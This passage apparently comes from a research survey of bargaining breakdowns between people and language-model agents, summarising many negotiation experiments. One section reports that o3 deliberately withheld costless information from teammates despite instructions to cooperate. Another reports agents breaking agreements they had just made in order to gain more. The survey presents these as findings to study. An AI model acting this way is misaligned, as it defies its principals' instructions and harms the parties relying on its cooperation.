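An equal split is a less obvious compromise when one side could do much better than the other without a deal. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reports an experiment in which 288 students in Munich bargained over a prize of 549 points. Players who failed to agree fought for the prize by buying units of effort, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total effort. In half of the sessions, a unit cost one player 4 points and the other 5. In the rest, it cost 2 and 7, so one player was much stronger.

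In some sessions, the players made simultaneous demands. In others, the software proposed a split based on their relative strength, which took effect only if both accepted it. Fighting used up so much of the prize that a peaceful split was feasible in every case.

| Breakdown rate | Nearly equal strength | Unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Players chose their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Software proposed a split | 33.6% | 35.9% |

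When the players are nearly equal in strength, one can expect 169 points from a fight and the other 108, so both do better with an equal split of about 275 points each. When their strengths are unequal, the stronger player can expect 332 points from fighting and should therefore refuse an equal split. Many other divisions would still leave both players better off than fighting, but none is an obvious choice.

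When unequal players agreed, the weaker one often got nearly all of the gain from avoiding a fight. This made the division as close to equal as the stronger player could reasonably accept, which suggests that the idea of an equal split still influenced the players.

Fights between unequal players were also cheaper, so the players had less reason to avoid them. This can't be the whole explanation, because such fights were also somewhat cheaper in the sessions with a proposed split, where the breakdown rate hardly changed.

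The proposals prevented many breakdowns between unequal players but may have caused some between nearly equal ones. The weaker player was more likely to reject them. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some weaker players fought because fighting was their only chance of ending up ahead. A marketplace for agents could easily propose terms in the same way, but these results suggest doing so mainly when the two sides have very different alternatives.

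### Driving agents that raised their demands

In theories of commitment and imitation, a bargainer holds firm or gives in. Some language model agents have instead raised their demands during the talks. In October 2026, Zhou, Chen and Li studied this in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, using two copies of Google's Gemma3-12B, a small downloadable model. One represented all the self-driving cars on a road and the other all the human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal once the claims added up to no more than the whole. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10%.

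The prompts gave each agent a goal. An aggressive agent had to get as much of the road as possible for its own side, even if this left less for the other. A fair agent had to find a division that was fair to both sides. The prompts also described the side's character, for example as "self-interested, assertive, and willing to bargain aggressively", and told the agent to stay consistent with it throughout.

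The agents failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials. The table breaks down these failures by objective, with 270 trials in each row. These figures are derived from the published agreement rates and totals.

| Objectives | Failures | Breakdown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 187 | 69% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 101 | 37% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 41 | 15% |
| Both fair | 1 | 0.4% |

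The overall failure rate of 31% therefore depends mostly on the mix of prompts that Zhou and colleagues chose. It doesn't measure how often Gemma would hold out if nobody told it to bargain aggressively.

Failure also lost less value than in the demand game. After five rounds without a deal, the software divided the road in proportion to the traffic on each side. The agents knew this rule from the start, so they could have agreed to the same division in round 1, when it would have been worth 52% more to each of them. All 330 failures were therefore inefficient. By the fifth round, though, delay had used up 34% of the value, and refusing a deal did not reduce the total value any further. At that point, an agent was right to refuse an offer that gave it a smaller share than the rule would.

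Zhou and colleagues counted a trial as escalating if an agent criticised its opponent's position or pressed it to change, and the opponent responded by raising its claim. This happened in every failed trial but in only 20 of the 750 trials that ended in agreement (2.7%). In one failed trial, the agents' combined claims rose from 105% of the road to 113%, 115%, 130% and then 142%.

This contrast exaggerates how well escalation predicts failure. Failed trials always lasted five rounds, which gave the agents more opportunities to escalate. A trial that ended in round 1 could not contain escalation, because neither agent had an earlier claim to raise. Higher claims also make agreement harder by definition, so the association does not show that harsh language caused the failures.

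Trial length has less effect on a comparison of individual replies. After an opponent pressed them to change, agents in failed trials raised their claims 67% of the time and lowered them 24% of the time, compared with 42% and 52% in trials that ended in agreement. Their language differed much less, as agents responded to pressure with pressure of their own in 42% of cases in failed trials and 43% in successful ones. Experimenters who want early warning of a breakdown should therefore track agents' claims more closely than their tone.

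Giving both agents information about traffic and safety did not reliably increase agreement, and reduced it from 70% to 55% when only the human drivers' agent was fair. Both agents were told that human drivers need more space between cars, so the human drivers' agent may have come to see a larger share as fair. Agents with equal amounts of traffic agreed less often (57.5%) than those with unequal amounts (about 71%), whereas Herbst and colleagues found more agreement between nearly equal sides. Only 120 trials had equal traffic, and the study does not explain the difference.

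### Warm and dominant agents

Many people will write their own instructions for a bargaining agent, and some will ask it to be tough. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held over 120,000 negotiations (more than 180,000 in a later version of the study) about the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. A stronger model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics).

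Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in every kind of negotiation, but claimed less for themselves in the deals they closed. In negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this, so warm agents earned more overall. An average over closed deals alone would have hidden this advantage. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed but created less joint value. Dominance had no significant effect on how often they reached a deal.

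Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better instructions in other ways. The choice of model may matter more. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that often missed feasible deals in TERMS-Bench, and a friendly prompt can help much less when a model already reaches nearly every feasible deal.

A tough agent can open with a high demand and then concede quickly, as o3 did in the study by Bergemann and colleagues, or it can open with a high demand and hold to it, which is much riskier. A single dominance score could combine these two behaviors, which may be one reason dominance had no clear effect on agreement.

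### Choosing which agent to send

An owner usually has to choose an agent without knowing what kind of agent the other side will use. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) analysed this choice as a game, called a meta-game. They had nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based strategies divide sets of items that the two sides valued differently. One of the rule-based strategies insists on its demand, and another walks away. From the results, they estimated equilibria, which are mixes of agents in which no owner would gain by switching.

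The insistent strategy, called Tough, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and achieved the best balance of joint gains and fairness. These models are now old, so the ranking helps little in choosing an agent today. The test is still useful, because an agent that does well against reasonable opponents may concede too much to one that never concedes.

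The demand game shows why insistent agents could persist in a market. If owners could choose only between agents that demand 40 and agents that demand 60, in equilibrium a third would send the firmer kind. If fewer did, sending a firm agent would be profitable because it would usually meet one that gave way. If more did, firm agents would meet each other too often to be profitable. When an owner gains by sending a firm agent, other owners bear part of the harm because they face more breakdowns.

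More capable models may not remove this conflict between private and joint gains. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, reports that more capable models raised joint efficiency but also took more from weaker opponents. The breakdown rate could therefore fall while weaker agents get worse terms.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

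Some models bargain even when they have nothing to gain from it. In Yadav, Black and Sourbut's *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026), ten copies of a model each had to complete tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information was free, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, so they should always have sent what others asked for.

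The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple program completed by always requesting, sharing and submitting. In the middle column, the software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to share. In the last column, the software answered every request for the agents.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
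| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The three OpenAI models could do the work when the software shared information for them, so their main problem was failing to share it themselves. In its written reasoning, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these OpenAI models withheld information deliberately.

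The evidence is strongest for o3. In normal play, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, and its results became much worse when the software made the requests. A model that preferred to withhold information should have done badly in both conditions. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini or changed how it understood the task.

Yadav and colleagues also paid agents a bonus for each piece of information they shared, worth a tenth as much as a completed task. This nearly tripled o3's output and raised GPT-5-mini's by about 75%, but it made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. An agent following its instructions would not have needed the bonus, since sharing already increased the group's revenue at no cost. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only about half as many tasks as the simple program.

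## Bargaining over several issues in free conversation

People who bargain over a single price only have to divide a gain. When they bargain over several issues, they also have to find the combination of terms that produces the largest gain, and neither side knows enough to identify that combination alone.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the rent and the length of a lease. The landlord cares more about the rent, and the tenant cares more about the length. Each side earns the points below for getting its way on an issue, half as many for a compromise, and none for giving in.

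| | Landlord's points | Tenant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Getting its way on the rent | 80 | 40 |
| Getting its way on the length | 40 | 80 |
| Total if they compromise on both | 60 | 60 |
| Total if each wins the issue it values more | 80 | 80 |

Meeting halfway on everything looks fair, but it leaves each of them 20 points worse off than the trade.

A missed trade can also cause a breakdown. Suppose the landlord has another applicant worth 70 points to him, and the tenant has another flat worth 70 to her. Each would rather walk away than compromise on both issues. A deal is feasible, but only through a trade, so two people who settle one issue at a time could easily conclude that no deal exists.

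Some issues involve no conflict. The landlord and tenant may both want the lease to start on 1 March, while each assumes that the other wants 1 April. If they compromise on mid-March, both get a later date than they wanted. Researchers call such an issue compatible, and they call an agreement that overlooks a shared interest a lose-lose agreement.

### What people overlook

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments and finds that people often make lose-lose agreements. It also examines how these agreements relate to people's judgements of what the other side wants.

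Another set of experiments suggests that these judgements matter. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) compared teams with people negotiating alone. When at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and made a higher joint profit. Teams also found more trades and compatible interests. Teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of non-friends and reached fewer agreements based on such trades and compatible interests.

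People can also find good trades without knowing exactly what the other side wants. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024) had people negotiate both a price and which issues the deal would cover. The participants often traded the efficient set of issues even though they lacked information about the individual ones. Being able to name a price for a bundle of issues, instead of pricing each one separately, was critical. Successful pairs tended to alternate offers, with each side meeting the other's latest demand halfway.

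When people knew more about each other's values and costs, they agreed more often if the surplus was small, but took more risks and disagreed more about what was fair if the surplus was large. In a 2021 draft, Bochet and colleagues reported that these effects offset each other, so efficiency did not rise. Erdogan and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models bargaining over a price, where disclosure helped most when the surplus was small.

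### Early tests of language models

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 in negotiations over one or two issues. Two copies of a model negotiated for up to ten rounds, for example over a rental agreement. Each copy was given only its own payoffs, and both got nothing if they failed to settle every issue.

When the two copies wanted opposite things on both issues but valued the issues differently, GPT-4 reached agreement in 5% of games, GPT-3.5 in 35% and Claude 2 in 68%. In the agreements they did reach, the models averaged between 0.52 and 0.55. An even split was worth 0.50 to each side, so they had found almost none of the value available from trading.

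Even in a game with one compatible issue, where both sides wanted the same outcome, two copies of GPT-4 agreed only 58% of the time, although they got 99% of the maximum when they did. A conflict of interest cannot explain those failures. GPT-4 used an average of 9.6 of its ten rounds across all games, so it may have kept talking until the game ended. The scoring was also strict, since Davidson and colleagues counted an agreement only if the two agents' private notes matched.

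### Five issues and 1,440 contracts

These models are long out of date, but newer small models did just as badly on a harder task in 2026. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, Lee (2026) studied whether agents from different companies could save money by writing to each other in a shorter notation. The agents negotiated a purchase with five issues: number of seats, unit price, contract length, support level and start date. A program listed exactly which of the 1,440 possible contracts both sides could accept. Lee set the agents' minimum requirements so that many contracts qualified in some cases, few in others and none in the rest.

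The main pair was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning switched off. They negotiated in ordinary English, in a notation they had first agreed on, or in one that Lee supplied. The last two rows below are calculated from the published totals.

| | English | Agreed notation | Supplied notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 118 | 135 | 112 |
| Deals | 1 | 9 | 0 |
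| Impasse declared, feasible cases | 39 of 77 (51%) | 70 of 90 (78%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Impasse declared, infeasible cases | 26 of 41 (63%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Breakdown rate, at least | 99% | 90% | 100% |

Lee reports how often the agents declared an impasse in feasible cases, but this measure leaves out negotiations that ran out of turns. The main pair made only one deal in English, so at least 76 of its 77 feasible cases failed. Across all three pairs of models, the agents declared an impasse in 102 of 241 feasible cases in English, but at least 184 (76%) ended without an acceptable contract.

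The shorter notations therefore mainly led agents to declare an impasse in negotiations that would otherwise have run out of turns, and did not cause most of the breakdowns. Formatting errors don't explain the failures either, because the main pair followed the supplied notation almost perfectly and still made no deals. The agents were able to agree on a notation in 121 of 135 negotiations, but then agreed on the purchase itself in only nine.

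They also gave up almost as often when a deal was possible as when it was not. An agent that had searched properly for an acceptable contract should have declared an impasse much more often when no deal was possible.

These results are weak evidence about stronger models, and Lee warns that they do not transfer to models with reasoning switched on. Lee did not compare this negotiation with a simpler one, so the number of issues may not have been the main difficulty. Lee also did not separate the effects of poor search from those of having too few turns.

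### Knowing what the other side wants

Larger models with reasoning usually reached a deal when negotiating twice as many terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The ten terms included price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

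An agent's reservation value was the value of the worst contract within its permitted range. The two sides' ranges overlapped, so an agreement acceptable to both was possible in every case. Each model negotiated 100 times in each condition. The last two columns below give Qwen's results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Breakdown rate, Qwen | Breakdown rate, DeepSeek | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
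|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 11% | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Only the buyer | 12% | 5% | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Only the seller | 22% | 10% | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 14% | 8% | 0.729 | 0.419 |

In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, often before any serious bargaining. Yet when only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent mentioned than on how much the agents cared about price.

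Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents understood each other's preferences but could not use this knowledge to their advantage. This failure would worry the selling agent's owner, but it did not necessarily waste any value. If a seller gives up something that the buyer values more, their total gain rises even if the seller gets nothing back. When both sides were informed, their combined result rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and their agreements left less room for improvements that would have helped one side without hurting the other.

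Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents plan a trade before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand. Among informed Qwen agents, the breakdown rate rose from 13% to 20%. This is weak evidence that planning did harm, because the rate also varied when the design stayed the same. When neither side was informed and neither had to plan, Qwen's breakdown rate was 13% in the first experiment and 5% in the second. But planning did not solve the problem, and one conversation suggests why. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance on its old car, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both trades were sensible, but each required the other side to concede on the allowance.

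### Agreements that agents did not keep

Agents can also agree to a deal and then fail to carry it out. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this with a game in which two agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. In each of four rounds, both agents can send up to five messages before submitting their purchases separately. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round.

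Yao and colleagues ran 720 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only problems that every model could solve alone when given all the information, so the models could do the necessary calculations.

The agents asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when their interests conflicted most and 6.9% when both could get their best result at once. When copies of the same model played each other in the games with the most conflict, exchanging messages cut the rate from 78% to 31%. Conversation also helps people a great deal when they bargain over hidden prices.

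Pairs of different models often did better than copies of the same one, perhaps because identical agents are more likely to claim the same resources. At the highest level of conflict, Claude and GPT-5 mini overdrew in 10.6% of rounds when paired, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Claude and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. A breakdown rate from self-play may therefore not predict how a model will do against different models.

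Many of the failed rounds followed an apparent agreement. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations, and it identified a broken agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which agents asked for too much. Its labels matched those of human readers only moderately well, so this figure is approximate. The researchers also read transcripts themselves and found two recurring patterns. Some agents worked out a new purchase from scratch, and their private reasoning never mentioned the division they had proposed. Others proposed a plan, got their partner's consent, and then switched to a purchase that looked more profitable.

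Yao and colleagues treat both patterns as failures of shared reference, meaning that the agent did not connect words such as "I'll take six stone" with its later decision. This explanation fits the first pattern well, but the second could also be an attempt to gain at the partner's expense.

Agents also stuck to poor divisions. Yao and colleagues identified 339 rounds in which a pair had kept within the supply but missed the best joint result on a problem it had seen before. In 29% of those rounds, the pair repeated its previous purchases exactly.

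The evidence that agents lost value through token gestures of fairness is weaker. They took equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. That is about the same as the rate for all rounds, which was roughly 48% based on the average of the published rates.

For one pair of models, Yao and colleagues revealed all the projects to both sides. The agents then made excessive demands less often (8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%), so hidden information had caused some of the failures. But they broke agreements almost as often as before (13.8%, down from 14.8%) and repeated poor divisions about twice as often.

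### What reasoning before each turn changes

Agents sometimes break an agreement because they write down the wrong thing at the end. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with reasoning switched on and off. In one game, two copies of a model discussed how to divide a set of items that they valued differently. Each then submitted a secret list of the items it wanted. Both scored points if the lists were compatible and nothing otherwise.

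Reasoning made some models much more likely to reach agreement. In English games where each agent pursued its own score, GPT-5 reached agreement 28% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. Claude 4 had less room to improve and rose from 85% to 95%.

Hakimov and colleagues also sorted the failures by whether an agent submitted a list that did not match the discussion or submitted one before the two agents had properly discussed a division. The table combines two versions of the game, one in which agents pursued their own score and one in which they pursued the joint score. It covers up to 40 English games for each model and setting.

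| Model | Wrong list, reasoning off | Too early, reasoning off | Wrong list, reasoning on | Too early, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen-3 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0 | 37 | 0 | 28 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5 could usually discuss a division but then submitted something else, such as the other player's share or the entire set of items. Reasoning almost eliminated this error. Reasoning helped Nemotron much less. This small model from Nvidia nearly always submitted a list without sending any messages. Its reasoning often mentioned that the other player's values were unknown, but did not seem to include the option of asking about them.

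Reasoning also made GPT-5 almost four times as expensive to run. When each agent pursued its own score, a version of Llama that another company had retrained to reason reached agreement in 4 of 20 games, compared with 8 of 20 for the ordinary version. The retraining, rather than the reasoning itself, may have caused the drop.

The rules of these two games also make failure more likely. In both, the agents talk first and then submit separate decisions, so one careless entry can make a deal fail. If one agent accepts a specific written offer, as in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the two cannot end up with different terms. Such a mismatch could still matter to a company whose agent agrees to one thing by email and enters another in the purchasing system.

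### Telling a missed deal from a refused one

An agent that never finds a good deal needs help with searching, while one that refuses a good deal may need different instructions. Experimenters can often tell which problem occurred from a transcript, but not from a breakdown rate. If they know both sides' payoffs, they can have a program score every complete offer and check whether it would have left both sides better off than no deal.

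| What happened in the failed negotiation | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| Neither agent made an offer that would have benefited both | They did not find a deal, or both held out for more |
| One agent made such an offer and the other rejected it | Refusal |
| Such an offer was still open when the talks ended | They ran out of time |
| Both agreed, but their final decisions did not match | They lost a deal they had found |

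The first row is the hardest to interpret. In the lease example, the landlord may never have thought of trading lease length for rent, or he may have thought of it but insisted on getting his way on both issues, hoping the tenant would give in. If his written reasoning mentions the trade, he was probably holding out.

An agent's reasoning can also show why it rejected a good offer. In the study by Erdogan and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning showed that it refused deliberately. Another agent might reject the same offer because it added up its points incorrectly, and the two conversations may look alike to the other side.

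An agent's written reasoning does not always show what caused its decision, so the experimenter should test the explanation. After a failed negotiation, she can privately show each agent a contract that would benefit both and ask for a final yes or no. If both accept, they could recognise a good deal but had either failed to find it or held out too long. If one refuses, more help with searching would not have produced that agreement.

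The program can only score complete offers, but agents who talk freely may agree on the price and delivery date without ever mentioning the warranty. In the car negotiations, the software filled in missing terms from the previous offer, so there was usually a full contract to score. Other experimenters could do the same and show the agents the current contract at every turn. This might prevent some breakdowns as well as help classify them, so an experimenter who wants to measure how well agents keep track of their own agreements should hide the contract from them.

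## Running human experiments on language models

Most of the experiments described so far tested either people or models. If people fail to agree in 16% of cases in one game and models fail in 1% of cases in another, the difference may come from the games. Several researchers have therefore put people and models under the same rules. This rules out some explanations but not all, because a model earns no money, may have been trained on text about the game, and often bargains with a copy of itself.

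### A trading game for people and models

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value of between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could therefore sell them to one who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain. Each player made three proposals, which the other two could accept or reject. People played two games and were paid their gains from one of them in cash.

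Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a purpose-built program. The program tracked which values its opponents might have, ruled some out after every response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The last two columns below give averages for accepted trades in the three-colour game.

| | Efficiency, two colours | Efficiency, three colours | Efficiency, four colours | Proposer's gain | Chips given per chip received |
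|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Program | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

Groups of GPT-4o copies were about as efficient as groups of people, but they traded differently. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received, and the other copies usually accepted. People swapped chips at close to one for one and had more offers rejected. The program asked for the most and its opponents often refused, but its groups realised the most surplus.

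Qian and colleagues describe these differences in words, without rejection rates. Each group had nine chances to trade, so a rejection in this game is not a breakdown. The program rejected only offers that would have gained it nothing. An experimenter comparing breakdowns in such a game should count only rejections of profitable offers.

Both models date from spring 2024, and newer ones have long since superseded them.

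### Business students and GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes over 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions with students at the end of MBA negotiation courses. Only 23 of those sessions were between two people, and in the other 144 a student bargained with GPT-5.

Students and GPT-5 failed to reach a deal in 7.9% of 89 talks about the price of a small property and in 7.3% of 55 talks about a job offer, although a deal was feasible every time. GPT-5 failed to reach a deal in 3.9% of its negotiations with other models. This is weak evidence that people made breakdown more likely, because the human sessions contained only 11 failures and the scenarios were not all the same. GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus in the property talks and 46% in the job talks, though the difference from an equal split in the job talks could be due to chance.

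The 23 pairs of students negotiated a different job offer and realised 87.4% of the available surplus on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues do not give a breakdown rate for them. A single failure scored as zero would have raised the standard deviation to at least 19 points, so either every pair agreed or the average leaves out the failures.

The same problem affects the results for models. Zhu and colleagues had 13 models each negotiate this job offer 20 times with a copy of itself. They then repeated the test with "scaffolding", software that had the model update private notes on the offers so far and write a plan before each message. They conclude that scaffolding enabled models to surpass people. The figures below combine their results for all 13 models.

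| | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Verified deals | 240 of 260 (92%) | 222 of 260 (85%) |
| Efficiency, verified deals only | 86% | 92% |
| Efficiency, other negotiations scored as zero | 79% | 78% |

Scaffolding improved the deals that closed but reduced their number, and the two effects cancel out. Agents may have reached some of the missing deals but recorded them in the wrong format, so the last row could understate the benefit of scaffolding.

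Unlike the students, the models had also passed a selection test. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, of which 149 reached this test. They kept the 20 that closed this same job offer in all six trial runs. They later added some newer models, but the 92% figure is still for models chosen largely for their ability to close the deal. The pool included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and stronger models have since succeeded all three.

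### How people and models concede

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reused a house sale from an earlier human experiment. The seller would accept at least $225,000 and the buyer would pay at most $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale 100 times with a copy of itself. The median price among people was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

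To describe how each side conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the level around which the offers centre, b is half the total movement, a is the pace and c sets the timing. The curve is steepest over a stretch of about 1.32/|a| rounds. In talks lasting T rounds, the share outside this stretch is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T). For human buyers the share was 0.64, so they made most of their concessions in about a third of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini buyers it was 0.008, so they conceded steadily throughout.

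The prices are more reliable than the curves, because talks lasted only five or six rounds and the curve has four parameters. None of the measures counts failed negotiations. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, all now superseded, so their results cannot establish this. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini missed far more deals than any newer model, which suggests the opposite.

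Models sometimes make moves that are rare among people, whose offers usually get closer to a settlement. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a buyer that offered $480 for a camera, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then went back to $480.

Language models can also produce a human-like result for a different reason than people do. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the paper that introduced NegotiationArena, found a correlation of 0.716 between the opening price and the final price. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call anchoring and attribute to a bias in judgement. But the models tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers, which would produce the correlation by itself, since a higher opening price raises every later midpoint.

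### Are models keener to agree?

Kirshner, Pan and Wu, in *Talking terms*, had models negotiate price and quantity as suppliers and retailers, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The models bargained much as people did but were more inclined to agree. This made them more efficient, though it may also have made their deals more unequal. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (2026), a summary on a logistics company's website, the researchers suggest that the models assume "any agreement is better than no agreement", possibly because of training that rewards cooperative replies.

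If that explanation is right, models should also sign deals they ought to refuse, and many do. One of the selection tests in PieArena was a land sale in which the buyer needed to use the site freely and the seller insisted on preserving its current use. Of 232 models, 83 failed to walk away at least once in six attempts. But the models in TERMS-Bench almost never signed a deal in an infeasible case, so the explanation does not fit most of the stronger models.

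Models also do not always agree readily. The small models in Lee's five-issue purchase almost never reached a deal, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest let most of its deals expire when it had no access to the clock. The finding by Kirshner and colleagues may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

### Instructions instead of money

Human participants in a bargaining experiment usually want the money. An experimenter can only tell a model to pursue points, and the instruction may affect the model's behavior too little or too much.

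Qian and colleagues told their models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of 30 cents on its accepted proposals, and at least half of them lost money. Gemini had either ignored the instruction or miscalculated, but an analyst who assumed it was following the instruction might mistake the losses for generosity.

An instruction can also create the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Almost no negotiations failed when Zhou and colleagues told both driving agents to be fair, but most failed when both were told to be aggressive. Paid people don't all have the same goal. When Qian's participants described their strategies, 112 answers mentioned profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. A model told only to maximise its earnings is therefore a poor guide to what paid people would do, though it may be a good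 guide to what an agent would do if its owner gave it the same instruction.

Higher stakes are harder to reproduce with language models. The Indian villagers who could lose months of pay by rejecting a low offer had a strong reason to accept it, but raising the sum for a model only changes a number in the prompt.

The best check is to change the payoffs so that an agent following its instructions must behave differently. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting an offer, and only one of 12 models adjusted reliably. Liang and Xu removed a 10% cost of delay, and their agents took only 0.6 rounds longer. An experimenter should also compare agents told to maximise their own earnings, agents told to maximise joint earnings, and agents given no goal.

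### One model, many samples

Human participants differ in experience, temperament and attention, while runs of one model with the same prompt differ only because the software picks words partly at random. The experimenter can set how random that choice is. Qian and colleagues chose a middle setting because a lower one might have produced the same few trades repeatedly, and a higher one might have produced invalid trades.

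The resulting spread can be much narrower than among people. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 4.5's results in the PieArena job offer was about 2.5 percentage points without scaffolding, compared with 8.5 for the student pairs. For o4-mini it was about 8.3. A narrow spread makes it easy to show that one model differs from people in one scenario, but testing whether models in general do takes more models, scenarios and prompts, not just more runs.

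Prompts written by different people can add variety to agents' results. Qian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The agents' results varied more than those of people who negotiated for themselves.

Some researchers want to use models to learn about people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of methods for negotiation research, describes a "mixed-subjects" design that combines a large set of model predictions with a smaller set of human results, so it does not need to assume that models behave like people. Suppose a model predicts a breakdown rate of 5% over 1,000 cases. People also play 100 of those cases, for which the model predicted a rate of 6% but the human rate is 16%. The simplest correction adds the ten-point error to the overall prediction,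 giving 15%.

### Wording and model versions

Small changes to a prompt can affect the result more than the condition being studied. In one version of the house sale, Shah and colleagues gave the buyer the stronger position, with a good alternative and little time pressure. When the prompt included details of the house and similar properties nearby, o4-mini's median price was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. Without those details, it was $225,000, the least the seller would accept.

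Opening offers and the division of the surplus also shifted with the language of the prompt in work by Sinha and colleagues, cited in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026).

The same change can affect models differently. In PieArena's negotiations between different models, scaffolding lowered Grok-3's deal rate from 93.3% to 86.8% but raised Claude Opus 4.5's from 93.5% to 94.7%. Liang and Xu used one fixed prompt for all nine of their models, so that differences in results would come from the models. This makes the comparison fair for that prompt, but another prompt could change the ranking. A better study would test several prompts that a reasonable owner might use and report the breakdown rate for each.

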